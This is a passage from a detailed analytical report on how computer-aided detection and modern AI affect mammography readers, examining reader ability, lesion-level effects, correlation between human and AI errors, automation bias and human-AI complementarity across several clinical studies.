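The paper does not report results for the other two groups, which contain about 930 decisions. But the 2005 analysis counted every decision about a cancer that changed between the two conditions. Out of 2,988 pairs of decisions, 220 were better with CAD and 202 were worse, a net gain of 18. The net change across the two unreported groups must therefore be about zero.

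So the gain was more than twice as large as the loss. Without the loss among the best six readers, sensitivity would have risen by about 1.0 point instead of the 0.6 points found in these paired decisions. The average change was small mainly because the gain was small, although the loss also offset part of it.

CAD had little room to help on the easy cancers. All 50 readers had recalled 18 of the 45 without CAD, so on those 18 it could only do harm. It did very little, as readers using CAD missed them four times in about 900 readings. The difficult cancers left much more room for improvement, since the 44 less discriminating readers had missed 71% of them. The near-zero total for the unreported groups suggests that these readers gained almost nothing on the difficult cancers. Otherwise, they must have gained while the best readers lost about as many correct decisions on easy cancers.

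Sorting the decisions by whether CAD was right gives better evidence of opposing effects. These counts come from the 2005 analysis and include the healthy women.

| | Decisions better with CAD | Decisions worse with CAD | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly prompted | 147 | 113 | +34 |
| Cancer, missed by CAD | 73 | 89 | −16 |
| Healthy, no prompts | 103 | 42 | +61 |
| Healthy, at least one prompt | 443 | 495 | −52 |

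Readers did better with CAD where it was right and worse where it was wrong. Among healthy women, the two effects almost cancelled out. When CAD placed no prompts on a healthy woman's mammogram, the false recall rate fell from 15.5% to 9.7%. When it placed at least one, the rate rose from 18.9% to 20.0%. Because about five times as many healthy women had prompts as had none, the small rise offset most of the large fall.

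The figures for the cancers fit the formula from the beginning, in which the change in sensitivity is the gain from correct prompts minus the loss from cancers the aid misses. CAD correctly prompted three-quarters of the cancers and raised sensitivity on those by about 1.6 points. On the quarter it missed, sensitivity fell by about 2.3 points. The net gain is 0.75 × 1.6 − 0.25 × 2.3, or again about 0.6 points.

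Because readers are inconsistent, some of the 422 changed decisions about cancers would have changed even if both readings had been done without CAD. The trial did not include a second reading without CAD, so how many is unknown. But random inconsistency would not make decisions improve more often where CAD was right. If CAD's correctness had no influence, the probability of an association this large among the cancers would be 0.027 by a standard test. That test wrongly treats decisions about the same cancer as independent. A test that uses one figure per case avoids this problem and gives 0.045 for cancers and 0.003 for healthy women. The evidence is therefore strong for the healthy women and borderline for the cancers.

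### How much of the best readers' loss was luck?

Another advantage of sorting by CAD's correctness is that regression to the mean cannot affect it, because CAD's output depends only on the images, not on how well anyone happened to read that day. Regression to the mean can affect the sorting by readers' ability, because Povyakalo and colleagues picked the best six readers by their scores without CAD and then measured how far they fell from those same scores.

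Without CAD, the six readers recalled 36 of 89 difficult cancers (one decision was missing), or 40%, against 29% for the other readers. Some of that lead may have been luck. In the extreme case, if all 50 readers were equally good at difficult cancers, the six would be expected to recall about 31% on a second reading, the average for all readers. Their rate would then fall by 10 points even if CAD had no effect. It actually fell by 14.5 points, so luck could account for around nine of the 13 lost decisions.

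It probably accounts for fewer, because the six readers are likely to be at least somewhat better than the rest. But the trial provides little evidence for this. Povyakalo and colleagues found no significant difference in sensitivity between the two groups of readers, on either easy or difficult cancers, and a fall of 10 points is well inside the confidence interval for the loss.

They argue that regression to the mean did not matter much, because readers' discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with their sensitivity (*p* = 0.08). If ability scores mostly reflect how rarely a reader recalls healthy women, then choosing the top scorers does not select readers who detected more cancers by luck.

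This reply is not convincing. A *p*-value of 0.08 from 50 readers is weak evidence that two quantities are unrelated, especially when one is part of the other. The six readers did have higher sensitivity without CAD, recalling 79% of the 60 cancers compared with 75% for the other readers. More than half of this difference came from the 15 difficult cancers.

Luck is less likely to explain the gain among the other 44 readers. They make up most of the sample, so their average luck cannot have been far from zero. If luck explained the whole difference between the groups on easy cancers, the expected improvement for the 44 on a second reading would have been about 0.3 points, but they improved by 1.6.

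Sorting the cancers by difficulty also creates regression to the mean, which would have partly concealed the pattern reported in the British data. With CAD, the difficult cancers became harder for the best readers, and the easy ones became easier for the others.

Povyakalo and colleagues could have tested the readers' part of the pattern by splitting the data, but the paper reports no such split.

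### What happened at each lesion

A recall does not show that the reader saw the cancer, because a reader may recall a woman for a harmless shadow in one part of the breast and overlook the tumour in another. Readers in the British trial had marked each suspicious area on a diagram and rated it from 1 to 5. *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) used these records to study individual lesions.

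One team member spent six months collecting the data, according to *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, AuntMinnieEurope's news story about the conference talk. The team traced CAD's prompts and an expert's outline of each cancer onto a transparent sheet, then laid it over each reader's diagram to see which marks matched. They covered 59 of the 60 cancers because the records for one had been lost. For most of the analysis, they excluded 14 cancers that every reader had recalled in both conditions.

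For the remaining 45 cancers, about 13.5% of recalls were for the wrong area. There were 196 of these wrong-area recalls with CAD and 196 without, so they do not explain the trial's average result. However, they make sensitivity only a rough measure of whether a reader has found the cancer.

The expert had identified 82 features of cancer in these 45 cases. With CAD, the share of readings in which the reader rated a feature as suspicious rose by 2.0 percentage points for the 48 features that CAD had correctly prompted and fell by 3.7 points for the other 34. The average change over all 82 was −0.4 points, so the effects did roughly cancel at the level of individual features. The gain is only just statistically significant, while the loss is clearer.

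False prompts had a larger effect than correct ones. When CAD prompted a harmless area in one of these cases, readers marked it 12.3 points more often and rated it suspicious 4.9 points more often. Readers were evidently looking at the prompts, which sometimes changed their judgment of an area as well as drawing their attention to it. One reader, thinking aloud for researchers during the wider project, said of one case, "without the prompt I'd probably let it go".

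Alberdi and colleagues then estimated how the effect of CAD varied with feature difficulty and reader ability, as in the case-level analysis, but only for features that CAD had prompted correctly. Less accurate readers gained most on features of moderate difficulty. A reader of ability 0.50 gained an estimated 10 to 20 points on a feature that 40% of readings had missed. The most accurate 10 to 20% of readers did worse with the prompt on features that about half of the readings had missed. They also found a significant loss on the easiest features.

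The idea that CAD helps weaker readers on harder cases probably comes from this lesion-level analysis. Its results differ from those of Povyakalo and colleagues partly because its scope is narrower. Their 2013 analysis covers all 60 cancers, including the 15 that CAD missed, and counts any recall as a success. The lesion-level analysis covers only correctly prompted features, and counts a success only if the reader rated the right spot as suspicious. Correct prompts can therefore help readers with harder features even if CAD doesn't help them with harder cancers overall, because CAD may leave many of those cancers without a correct prompt.

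The labels also exaggerate the difference between the studies. A feature missed in 40% of readings is of "moderate" difficulty in the 2008 study, but a cancer missed by 40% of readers counts as easy in the 2013 paper, where the dividing line is 50%. In the 2013 models, the gain was largest at a difficulty of 28%, or 30% when only correctly prompted cancers were included. In both studies, then, less accurate readers gained most on cancers that a substantial minority had missed. The studies differ on the easiest cases, where the 2008 study found a loss.

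The 2008 study dealt with regression to the mean by averaging difficulty and ability over the readings with and without CAD. A high-ranked reader's good luck is then about as likely to have come with CAD as without it, so on average luck no longer makes the best readers appear to decline. This works if chance affects both sets of readings equally. However, any real effect of CAD becomes part of the measure of difficulty, so a feature that prompts made easier counts as an easier feature.

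The best readers also did worse with CAD under this method, so their loss is harder to dismiss as an artefact. But the study used the same 50 people and the same cancers, so it does not independently confirm the loss. The loss is also puzzling because CAD had marked the right place in these cases. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that prompts may distract expert readers, or that experts who see many false prompts may start to treat a prompt on a doubtful area as a sign that the area is harmless. They did not test either explanation.

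In the paper, readers marked unprompted or wrongly prompted features of cancers 4.7 points less often with CAD than without it. AuntMinnieEurope reversed this finding, writing that readers were more likely to mark an area that lacked a prompt.

### Cancers that screening had missed

Other researchers tested CAD on sets containing only cancers that a reader had missed. An aid should help most with these cancers.

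Taylor and colleagues ran a second study of this kind, with 35 readers and 120 cases. Readers had previously missed all 44 cancers in the set, and the researchers gave preference to cancers that CAD had prompted. Even with this advantage, CAD raised sensitivity only from 78% to 81%, and the confidence interval for the change ran from −0.3 to 6.4 points. Although each cancer had been missed before, readers without CAD found 78% of them, so most were not difficult in the sense used here.

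An Italian study used harder cancers and found a larger effect. Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, asked 19 radiologists to read 120 mammograms from the Florence screening programme. All had originally been read as negative, but 31 of the women developed cancer within two years. The radiologists read the set without CAD, and again one to two weeks later with a printout of CAD's marks. Sensitivity rose from 32.2% without CAD to 42.1% with it, and 17 of the 19 radiologists improved.

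They also recalled more healthy women, 23.9% compared with 16.9%. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 therefore rose only from 0.15 to 0.18, a much smaller improvement than in sensitivity alone.

The benefit was larger for the more visible cancers. Eleven of the 31 cancers had shown a clear abnormality on the old mammogram, and sensitivity for these rose by 12.4 points, from 50.2% to 62.6%. The other 20 had shown only minimal signs, and sensitivity for these rose by 8.4 points, from 22.3% to 30.7%. That second rise is hardly larger than the 7-point rise in recalls of healthy women, so radiologists who recalled extra women at random would have found almost as many of these cancers.

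The scoring also favoured CAD. Ciatto and colleagues intended CAD only to add recalls, so they counted every woman a radiologist recalled in the first reading as recalled in the second, even if that radiologist then decided otherwise. Sensitivity therefore could not fall. And because readers are inconsistent, a second look would have added some recalls even without CAD.

The researchers report the decisions that the rule left out for the 16 cancers CAD had not marked. Radiologists were suspicious in 77 of 304 readings without CAD, but in only 31 with it. Counting those decisions as they were made would remove 46 of the 58 extra detections and put sensitivity with CAD at about 34%. Recalls of healthy women would presumably be lower too. The published gain therefore shows what CAD could achieve if missing marks never changed radiologists' minds, but in this study they often did.

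A Chicago team led by Robert Nishikawa also tested CAD on missed cancers. Health Imaging's *AJR* reports that sensitivity rose 10 percent and recalls also increased.

Presenting the same kind of software differently avoided the rise in recalls. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* describes a workstation that hides CAD's findings until the reader clicks on a suspicious area. The screen then shows whether CAD has found anything there and how malignant it rates the finding. Because findings elsewhere stay hidden, the software can help readers judge areas they have already noticed but cannot alert them to cancers they have overlooked.

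Nine readers interpreted 120 cases from the Dutch screening programme, in separate sessions with and without this system. Forty of the cases had a cancerous mass that the original readers had missed but reviewers could see in retrospect. Readers scored their suspicion of each area, so the researchers could compare sensitivity at equal rates of false recalls. Averaged over false-recall rates from 0 to 10%, readers correctly located 25.1% of the cancers without CAD and 34.8% with it (*p* = 0.012). They took no longer per case with CAD.

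This is the clearest evidence that pre-deep-learning software could help readers with difficult cancers. Two conditions may explain why it worked here. First, the researchers set the program to be very sensitive, but readers saw only the findings they clicked on. The program detected 33 of the 40 cancers with an average of two false findings per image, which would probably have been too many for readers to tolerate if all had been shown. Second, the system suited the mistakes readers were making. Readers often look at a cancer and judge it harmless, and a prompt that only shows where to look doesn't correct that judgment.

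The study had only nine readers, five of whom were not radiologists, and its cases included no cancers visible only as calcifications. It also did not compare the system directly with ordinary prompts. In an earlier experiment with a similar design, readers with limited training had not improved significantly with ordinary prompts.

### Reader skill in other studies

Studies other than the British trial give little evidence that weaker readers generally gained more from CAD. In Florence, radiologists' gains from CAD did not correlate with their sensitivity without it. The original analysis of the British trial had also shown no sign that CAD affected able and less able readers differently.

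Jung, Kang and colleagues (2014), in *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, compared seven specialist breast radiologists with 13 trainees on 100 cases, 30 of them cancers. With CAD, sensitivity rose by about 3 points in each group. Specificity rose from 70.8% to 73.3% among the specialists and fell from 73.3% to 69.6% among the trainees. None of these changes was statistically significant, but if anything, CAD helped the specialists more. The trainees also differ from the British readers, who each read at least 5,000 mammograms a year.

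In the Dutch study, CAD raised the non-radiologists' score from 25.2% to 39.2% and the radiologists' only from 24.9% to 29.3%. The two groups had performed equally well without CAD, so measured skill cannot explain the difference in benefit. The non-radiologists had practised on 60 training cases with the system, compared with between 10 and 30 for the radiologists, and they consulted it more often. The only reader who did worse with CAD was the best of the four radiologists, who fell from 30.2% to 25.7%. That fits the British pattern, but the two best readers of all nine were non-radiologists, and they gained 10 and 16 points.

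## Do aids fail on the same cases that people find hard?

CAD failed to prompt about a quarter of the cancers in the British trial. This matters little if readers find most of those cancers easily, but if readers also tend to miss them, CAD doesn't help with the cancers where help would be most useful.

### A model from software engineering

Engineers face the same problem when they build backup systems. A second program protects against the failures of the first only if the two rarely fail on the same input. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) describe a well-known experiment in which Knight and Leveson (1986) ran 27 independently developed versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Eckhardt and Lee had explained in 1985 how this can happen even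 when the programmers work separately. Some inputs are harder than others, and every version tends to fail on the hard ones.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied this reasoning to a reader who uses CAD. For a particular cancer, let *h* be the chance that the reader fails to notice it and *m* the chance that CAD fails to prompt it. If the reader examines the films before seeing the prompts, neither can influence the other, so the chance that both miss this cancer is *h* × *m*. Averaging over all cancers gives

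P(both miss) = mean of *h* × mean of *m* + cov(*h*, *m*).

The last term is the covariance, which measures whether *h* and *m* tend to be high for the same cancers. It is zero if the cancers that readers find hard are no harder than average for CAD, and the chance of a joint miss is then the product of the two average miss rates. The covariance is positive if the same cancers are hard for both, which makes joint misses more common, and negative if CAD does best on the cancers that readers find hardest. Strigini and his co-authors point out that such an aid could be very useful even if it did much worse on most other cancers.

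They doubted that real readers fit this model exactly, because it treats noticing a sign and judging it as separate steps and assumes that prompts do not change how a reader judges the rest of the film. They proposed a second model, in which the reader's chance of missing a cancer depends on whether CAD prompted it. The formula with *r*₁ and *r*₀ near the start of this report is a version of that model. The covariance formula is still useful for measuring how much help an aid could offer before readers react to it.

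### CAD in the British trial

Povyakalo and colleagues report how often readers and CAD, each working alone, missed the easy and the difficult cancers. The table combines their figures for CAD and for the 44 less discriminating readers. A reader's miss means not recalling the woman, even if the reader noticed the cancer.

| | 45 easy cancers | 15 difficult cancers | All 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader misses | 10.2% | 70.7% | 25.3% |
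| CAD misses | 17.8% | 73.3% | 31.7% |
| Both miss, if independent within each group | 1.8% | 51.9% | 14.3% |
| Both miss, if independent overall | | | 8.0% |

If their errors were independent overall, the reader and CAD would both miss 8.0% of the cancers (25.3% × 31.7%). Allowing for the difference between easy and difficult cancers raises this to 14.3%, so the covariance is 6.3 percentage points. Of the about 25 cancers in every 100 that a reader misses, CAD prompts only 11, whereas an aid with the same miss rate but independent errors would prompt 17.

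The 14.3% figure depends on the assumption that, within each group, CAD is no more likely to miss the cancers that readers miss than other cancers. Counts from the 2005 analysis of the same trial give the same figure without that assumption. Of the readers' 741 misses without CAD, 427 were on cancers that CAD also missed, and those 427 are 14.3% of all readings.

The close match is partly a coincidence, because the two calculations use different counts of the cancers CAD prompted. In the 2013 paper, the count is 41 of 60 when cancers are broken down by difficulty, but 45 when they are divided into screen-detected and interval cancers, as in the 2005 analysis. The paper does not explain the difference. If CAD prompted 45 cancers and its errors were independent of the readers' errors, both would miss the cancer in only 6.2% of readings. The actual rate was more than twice that.

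Error correlation puts this overlap on a standard scale:

error correlation = (P(both wrong) − *p*₁*p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the two always go wrong together. For CAD and the British readers it was about 0.43.

The 6-point covariance depends on the mix of cancers in the trial. A third were interval cancers, and CAD prompted only nine of these 20, compared with 36 of the 40 screen-detected cancers. If only a tenth of the cancers had been difficult, the covariance would have been about 3 points. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for CAD's sensitivity on the 15 difficult cancers is wide, from 8% to 55%.

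CAD's errors on difficult cancers can also affect the final decision more than its errors on easy ones. Strigini and colleagues give an invented example in which 90% of cancers are easy and 10% are difficult. CAD misses 7% of the easy cancers and 41% of the difficult ones. Readers miss 14% of easy cancers when CAD detects them and 18% when it doesn't. For difficult cancers, these rates are 40% and 90%. Overall, readers using CAD miss 18.9% of cancers. Cutting CAD's miss rate on easy cancers by 90% lowers this to 18.7%, while the same cut on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%.

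The example assumes that readers would react to prompts as they did before the improvement. Strigini and colleagues also warn against attributing the gap between 40% and 90% to harm from CAD's misses. The cancers in the difficult group may vary in difficulty, and if readers and CAD both tend to miss the hardest ones, the gap will appear even if readers ignore CAD completely.

### Does modern AI miss the same cancers?

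Modern AI works differently from CAD, but in the largest comparison it still missed many of the same cancers as readers. Larsen and colleagues (2022) ran Transpara on 122,969 examinations from Norway's screening programme, and Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024) give the counts in their review, *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence*. Of the 957 cancers, double reading missed 205, which later appeared as interval cancers. The AI missed 212, including 113 of those 205. If the errors were independent, both would have missed only about 45. The error correlation is 0.41, close to the figure for CAD.

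A study of tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, found a similar pattern. Manisha Bahl and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital counted the AI as right only if it marked the exact site of the cancer. The AI located 84.4% of 334 cancers that radiologists had found, but only 32.6% of 224 interval cancers, according to *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening*, a news story from the Radiological Society of North America.

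| Share of cancers that the aid missed | Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| CAD, British trial | 10% of 40 | 55% of 20 |
| Modern AI, Norway | 13% of 752 | 55% of 205 |
| Modern AI, tomosynthesis | 16% of 334 | 67% of 224 |

In every row, the aid did much worse on the cancers that readers had missed. Modern AI may still be better than CAD, because the missed cancers differed between the sets. The British interval cancers were all readers' errors, so they were visible on the film. The Norwegian and American sets also included cancers that left no visible sign on the image or had not yet developed. If about 80% of Norway's 205 interval cancers were invisible at the screen, as in England, that would be roughly 164, more than enough to account for all 113 joint misses.

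*Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025) reports on 148 interval cancers from an American hospital. At least three radiologists reviewed each earlier mammogram and sorted the cancers by what it showed. An AI scored the mammograms from 1 to 10, and a score of 8 or more counted as a flag. The AI flagged 90% of the cancers that readers had plainly missed, 89% of those with minimal signs that a reader could have acted on, and 72% of those with signs too slight to act on.

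These percentages suggest that the AI could catch most visible misses, but flagging an examination is a weak test. Zeng and colleagues estimate that for Transpara, which uses the same scale, scores of 8 or more produce false alarms in about 30% of all examinations. The AI in the American study also marked the correct location much less often than it flagged the examination, in 35% to 68% of cases depending on the visible type. Something other than the cancer must have triggered some of its flags, and these could direct a reader to the wrong location.

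AI also misses visible cancers. Sung Eun Song and colleagues in Seoul ran a commercial AI system on the mammograms of 1,082 women with 1,097 invasive cancers. RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* reports that the AI missed 14% of the cancers and that radiologists judged 62% of those actionable, meaning that the image showed enough to justify further tests. The AI was more likely to miss small cancers and those in dense tissue, which can also be hard for people, but radiologists had missed only about a third of the cancers that the AI missed.

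That third does not show whether the errors were correlated, because the news story does not give the radiologists' overall miss rate. A third is what we would expect from independent errors if radiologists missed a third of all the cancers in the study, but it would be a large overlap if they missed only a tenth.

*Large Mammography Study Affirms Value of AI in Breast Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2025) describes a Dutch study, led by Suzanne van Winkel, of 42,236 examinations. A single radiologist had a sensitivity of 46.9%, the AI 48.6%, and the two combined 60.2%. If the combination counted a cancer as found whenever either flagged it, both missed 39.8% of the cancers. With independent errors, both would have missed 27.3%, so the error correlation was about 0.50. All the sensitivities are low because the researchers also counted cancers diagnosed after later screens. Many of these were probably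 invisible at the time, which increases the joint misses.

Adding the AI still raised a single radiologist's sensitivity more than adding a second radiologist did, by 13.3 points compared with 4.8 (to 51.7%). This suggests that a radiologist's errors overlapped less with the AI's than with another radiologist's. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the two radiologists settled their disagreements by consensus, which can discard a correct suspicion, and the second may have known the first one's opinion. Specificity was also lower with the AI, at 95.8% compared with 97.7%.

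### Why studies of human misses are not enough

A cancer that one team of readers missed may be easy for another. Unaided readers recalled 32% of the previously missed cancers in the Florence study and 78% in the second study by Taylor and colleagues. News reports about AI and interval cancers tend to give one number, such as the third of missed cancers that Bahl's AI located. That number alone is not evidence that the AI detects cancers people cannot.

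Estimating the correlation between human and AI errors requires cases that clinicians got right as well as cases they missed. A study that starts from human misses has no cases where both the clinician and the AI were right, or where only the AI was wrong. If an AI finds 33% of the cancers that clinicians missed and 33% of those they found, its errors are independent of theirs. If it instead finds 84% of those they found, the errors are strongly correlated.

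Bahl and colleagues tested cancers that radiologists had found, but they chose how many of each kind to include. The correlation for a screening programme also depends on how common interval cancers are. The rates for the tomosynthesis AI imply an error correlation of 0.50 if there is one interval cancer for every three cancers that screening finds, as in England, and 0.38 if there is one for every nine.

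Studies that select cases on which an AI and human readers disagreed cannot show how often both fail on the same case. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) searched 1,829 examinations for cancers on which an AI and at least one reader had disagreed. They ended up with 15 that the AI had missed and 11 that a reader had missed, and asked 14 radiologists to describe them. The cancers that the AI had missed were smaller, with a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those a reader had missed. These results show how the errors differ, but the study excluded by design every cancer that both had missed.

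Amoei and colleagues propose that before adopting an AI, hospitals count the cases in which the clinician and the AI are both right, only the clinician is wrong, only the AI is wrong, and both are wrong. Clinicians would record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, and the hospital would score both against the true outcome. In the paper's invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the AI in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the AI's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. The example's rate of 1.5% is 2.1 times as high, although the correlation between their errors is only 0.10. When errors are rare, a small correlation can double the number of cases that both get wrong.

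The rate of joint errors is also hard to estimate precisely. With 1,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval for that 1.5% runs from 0.9% to 2.5%. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting an AI if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent, and requiring a larger audit if the interval includes that limit. At these error rates, an AI whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

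### Smaller studies and other specialties

The microcalcification study by Lewis and colleagues is the main evidence that people and AI fail on different mammograms. Only one of its 30 cases was hard for both, but that is about as many as we would expect if their errors were independent. Of the ten cancers, most readers missed four and the AI missed two, including one that most readers also missed. The researchers think that less experienced readers overlooked faint calcifications in two of the cancers that the AI caught. They also note that their group's previous work found similar patterns of difficulty in AI and human readers. With only ten cancers, the new study is too small to overturn that finding.

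Research on skin images provides stronger evidence that aids and people find the same cases hard. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained image-recognition networks of five designs and found that they all misclassified the same images more often than chance would explain. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of these images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. The dermatologists' agreement with the recorded diagnosis, measured by kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.61 on the images the networks had classified correctly and 0.08 on those they had misclassified.

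Cino and colleagues attribute part of this to poor image quality. The dermatologists had trouble with 18 of the 270 images because they were blurred or otherwise poor, and blur removes detail that both people and software need. But comparing images that every network got wrong with images that every network got right exaggerates how much the failures differ from ordinary cases. If a recorded diagnosis were incorrect, the networks and the dermatologists would also appear to fail together when both were right.

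AI systems can also fail on the same cases as each other. *ClinEdge* (2026) describes a test of seven systems on 32 difficult cases from real patients, many involving X-rays of bones and joints. All seven failed on 11 of the cases, and a majority chose the same wrong answer on most of the multiple-choice cases. A second AI may therefore be a poor check on the first. A person may be a better one. Amoei and colleagues cite a study by Zöller and colleagues (2025) that compared physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases and found that the models' errors differed more from the physicians' than from each other's.

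### How low does the error correlation need to be?

An error correlation of 0.4 or 0.5 still leaves many cases in which only the person or only the aid is wrong. Several theoretical papers from 2026 analyze when a person and an AI can use such cases to do better together than either would alone. This is a strict test, because an aid that improves a clinician's decisions still fails it if the aid alone would have been more accurate than the two together.

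*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who gives an AI's advice too much weight because they treat it as new evidence, even where it rests on information they already have. If little of their information overlaps, any AI can help unless it is so accurate that it would do better alone. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's judgement worse, and the two together outperform either alone only if the AI is moderately accurate. Above a certain level of overlap, the two together never outperform the better of them alone.

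Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, derive a limit on the correlation between a person's errors and an AI's. They argue that above this limit, no rule that combines the two answers and their stated confidence can beat the better member of the pair. They tested this on 4,000 person-AI pairs, using everyday pictures that both had sorted into 16 categories. Pairs below the limit gained 4.2 percentage points over their better member, and pairs above it gained a statistically insignificant 0.3 points.

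Guo and colleagues illustrate the limit with two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time, and suggest that a correlation of 0.80 would be too high for them but 0.40 would not. Their formula does not support this. For two members with the same accuracy *a*, it reduces to *a*²/(1 − *a*), which is 0.5 when both are guessing but 2.25 at 75% accuracy, higher than any correlation can be. They acknowledge that the formula is exact only near chance accuracy, so it provides no usable limit for mammography.

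Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, take an approach that does not require a model of confidence. Suppose the final decision always follows the clinician and the AI when they agree. The combination is then more accurate than either alone if and only if two conditions hold: the clinician is right more often than wrong when overruling the AI, and the AI is right more often than wrong when the clinician gives way to it.

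They checked these conditions in seven clinical datasets. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision. The error correlations in the table are calculated from the published counts.

| Task | AI | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician with AI | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | Real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 0.01 |
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 0.04 |
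| Ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 0.13 |
| Bleeding risk on colonoscopy | Simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 0.16 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | Simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 0.35 |
| Colorectal lesions | Real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 0.36 |
| Small-bowel lesions | Simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 0.37 |

Clinicians using the AI were more accurate than clinicians alone in all seven datasets, but more accurate than the AI alone in only three: spinal X-rays, ulcerative colitis and colorectal lesions. The correlation between the clinicians' errors and the AI's does not distinguish these three from the others. Clinicians using the AI outperformed the AI alone on colorectal lesions, where the correlation was 0.36, but not on knee MRI, where it was 0.04.

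Five of the seven AIs were simulated, so their correlations provide little evidence about how real systems fail. Of the two real ones, the spinal AI was tested on only 12 images, whereas the colorectal study used 504 video clips. The colorectal study's correlation of 0.36 is therefore more informative, and it is not far below the estimates from mammography.

How clinicians responded to disagreement with the AI explains the results better. In the knee study, the radiologist, the AI or both were right in 95% of readings, but the final decision was right in only 77%. When only the AI was right, radiologists switched to its answer 16% of the time. In the colorectal study, the endoscopist, the AI or both were right in 87% of readings, so there was less to gain. But endoscopists switched to the AI's answer in 77% of the cases where only the AI was right, and kept their own in 64% of the cases where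 only they were right.

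## How do readers behave when the aid misses a cancer?

The British CAD trial included only about 16 cancers that CAD had missed, too few to show reliably how readers respond to an aid miss. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases from the manufacturer's archive for *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004). Thirty of the cases were cancers, and CAD had missed 20 of them. It had placed no prompts on nine of those 20 and had prompted only harmless areas on the other 11.

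In Study 1, 20 readers from three British screening centres read the set with CAD's prompts. All had taken part in the earlier trial, where CAD found most of the cancers, and nobody told them that it did much worse on this set. On average they recalled 52% of the cancers, whereas readers using CAD in the trial had recalled 76%. Either CAD's misses had misled them or the new cancers were harder, so in Study 2, 19 other readers judged the same cases without CAD. They recalled 68% (*p* < 0.001 for the difference).

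The table shows how often each group recalled each kind of case. The last column, calculated from those percentages, compares the odds of recall.

| | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD | Odds without CAD ÷ odds with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers, correctly prompted | 81% | 90% | 2.1 |
| 11 cancers, only harmless areas prompted | 53% | 66% | 1.7 |
| 9 cancers, no prompts | 21% | 46% | 3.2 |
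| 12 healthy women, at least one prompt | 8% | 13% | 1.7 |
| 18 healthy women, no prompts | 6% | 12% | 2.1 |

The gap was widest for the nine cancers without any prompts. Two of these cancers were not recalled by any reader with CAD, but six of the 19 readers without CAD recalled one and four recalled the other.

The senior readers who rated the difficulty of the 30 cancers thought six may have been invisible on the films. When those six were excluded, sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without it, still a significant difference. Four of the six were among the nine cancers that CAD did not mark. On the other five unmarked cancers, sensitivity was 33% with CAD and 54% without it.

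These figures imply that readers recalled the four supposedly invisible cancers about 36% of the time without CAD and about 6% of the time with it. If the films showed no sign of cancer, CAD only prevented some recalls that were correct by chance. But some of these cancers may have been visible.

### Two groups that may have differed anyway

Readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every group. This included women whose cancers CAD had prompted correctly, where a missing prompt cannot explain the difference, though that difference was not statistically significant. In four of the table's five rows, the odds of recall were about twice as high without CAD as with it. For the nine unmarked cancers, they were 3.2 times as high, but this falls to 2.4 without the four cancers that may have been invisible. So most of the gap between the two studies seems to reflect a general difference in readiness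 to recall, and only part of it is specific to cancers without prompts.

CAD may have caused that general difference, but the two groups may also have differed from the start. The researchers could not assign readers at random, because they planned Study 2 only after seeing the results of Study 1. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. The task also differed slightly, with readers marking suspicious areas on a printed copy of the mammogram in Study 1 and on a blank diagram in Study 2.

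The earlier trial avoided these problems because the same readers judged every case with and without CAD, in random order. Their sensitivity on the cancers CAD missed fell by only about 2 points. The true effect in Study 1 may have been larger, since its cancers were harder and more of them had no prompts at all. But the earlier trial was better controlled, so a 25-point loss on unmarked cancers should not be taken as typical of CAD.

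### The same question with modern AI

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had the same readers judge the same cases with and without AI. Ten readers from the English screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with Lunit's software, which marked every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers and falsely flagged 14 of the 20 healthy women.

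On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% when they read alone to 39% with the AI, or from ten cancers to five or six.

Readers had found most of these cancers easily enough without help, which is partly why their detection rate could fall so far when the aid missed them. If readers working alone find only 10% of a group of cancers, their detection rate cannot fall by more than 10 percentage points when the aid misses those cancers. Aid misses are most common on hard cancers, but each miss can reduce detection more on an easier one.

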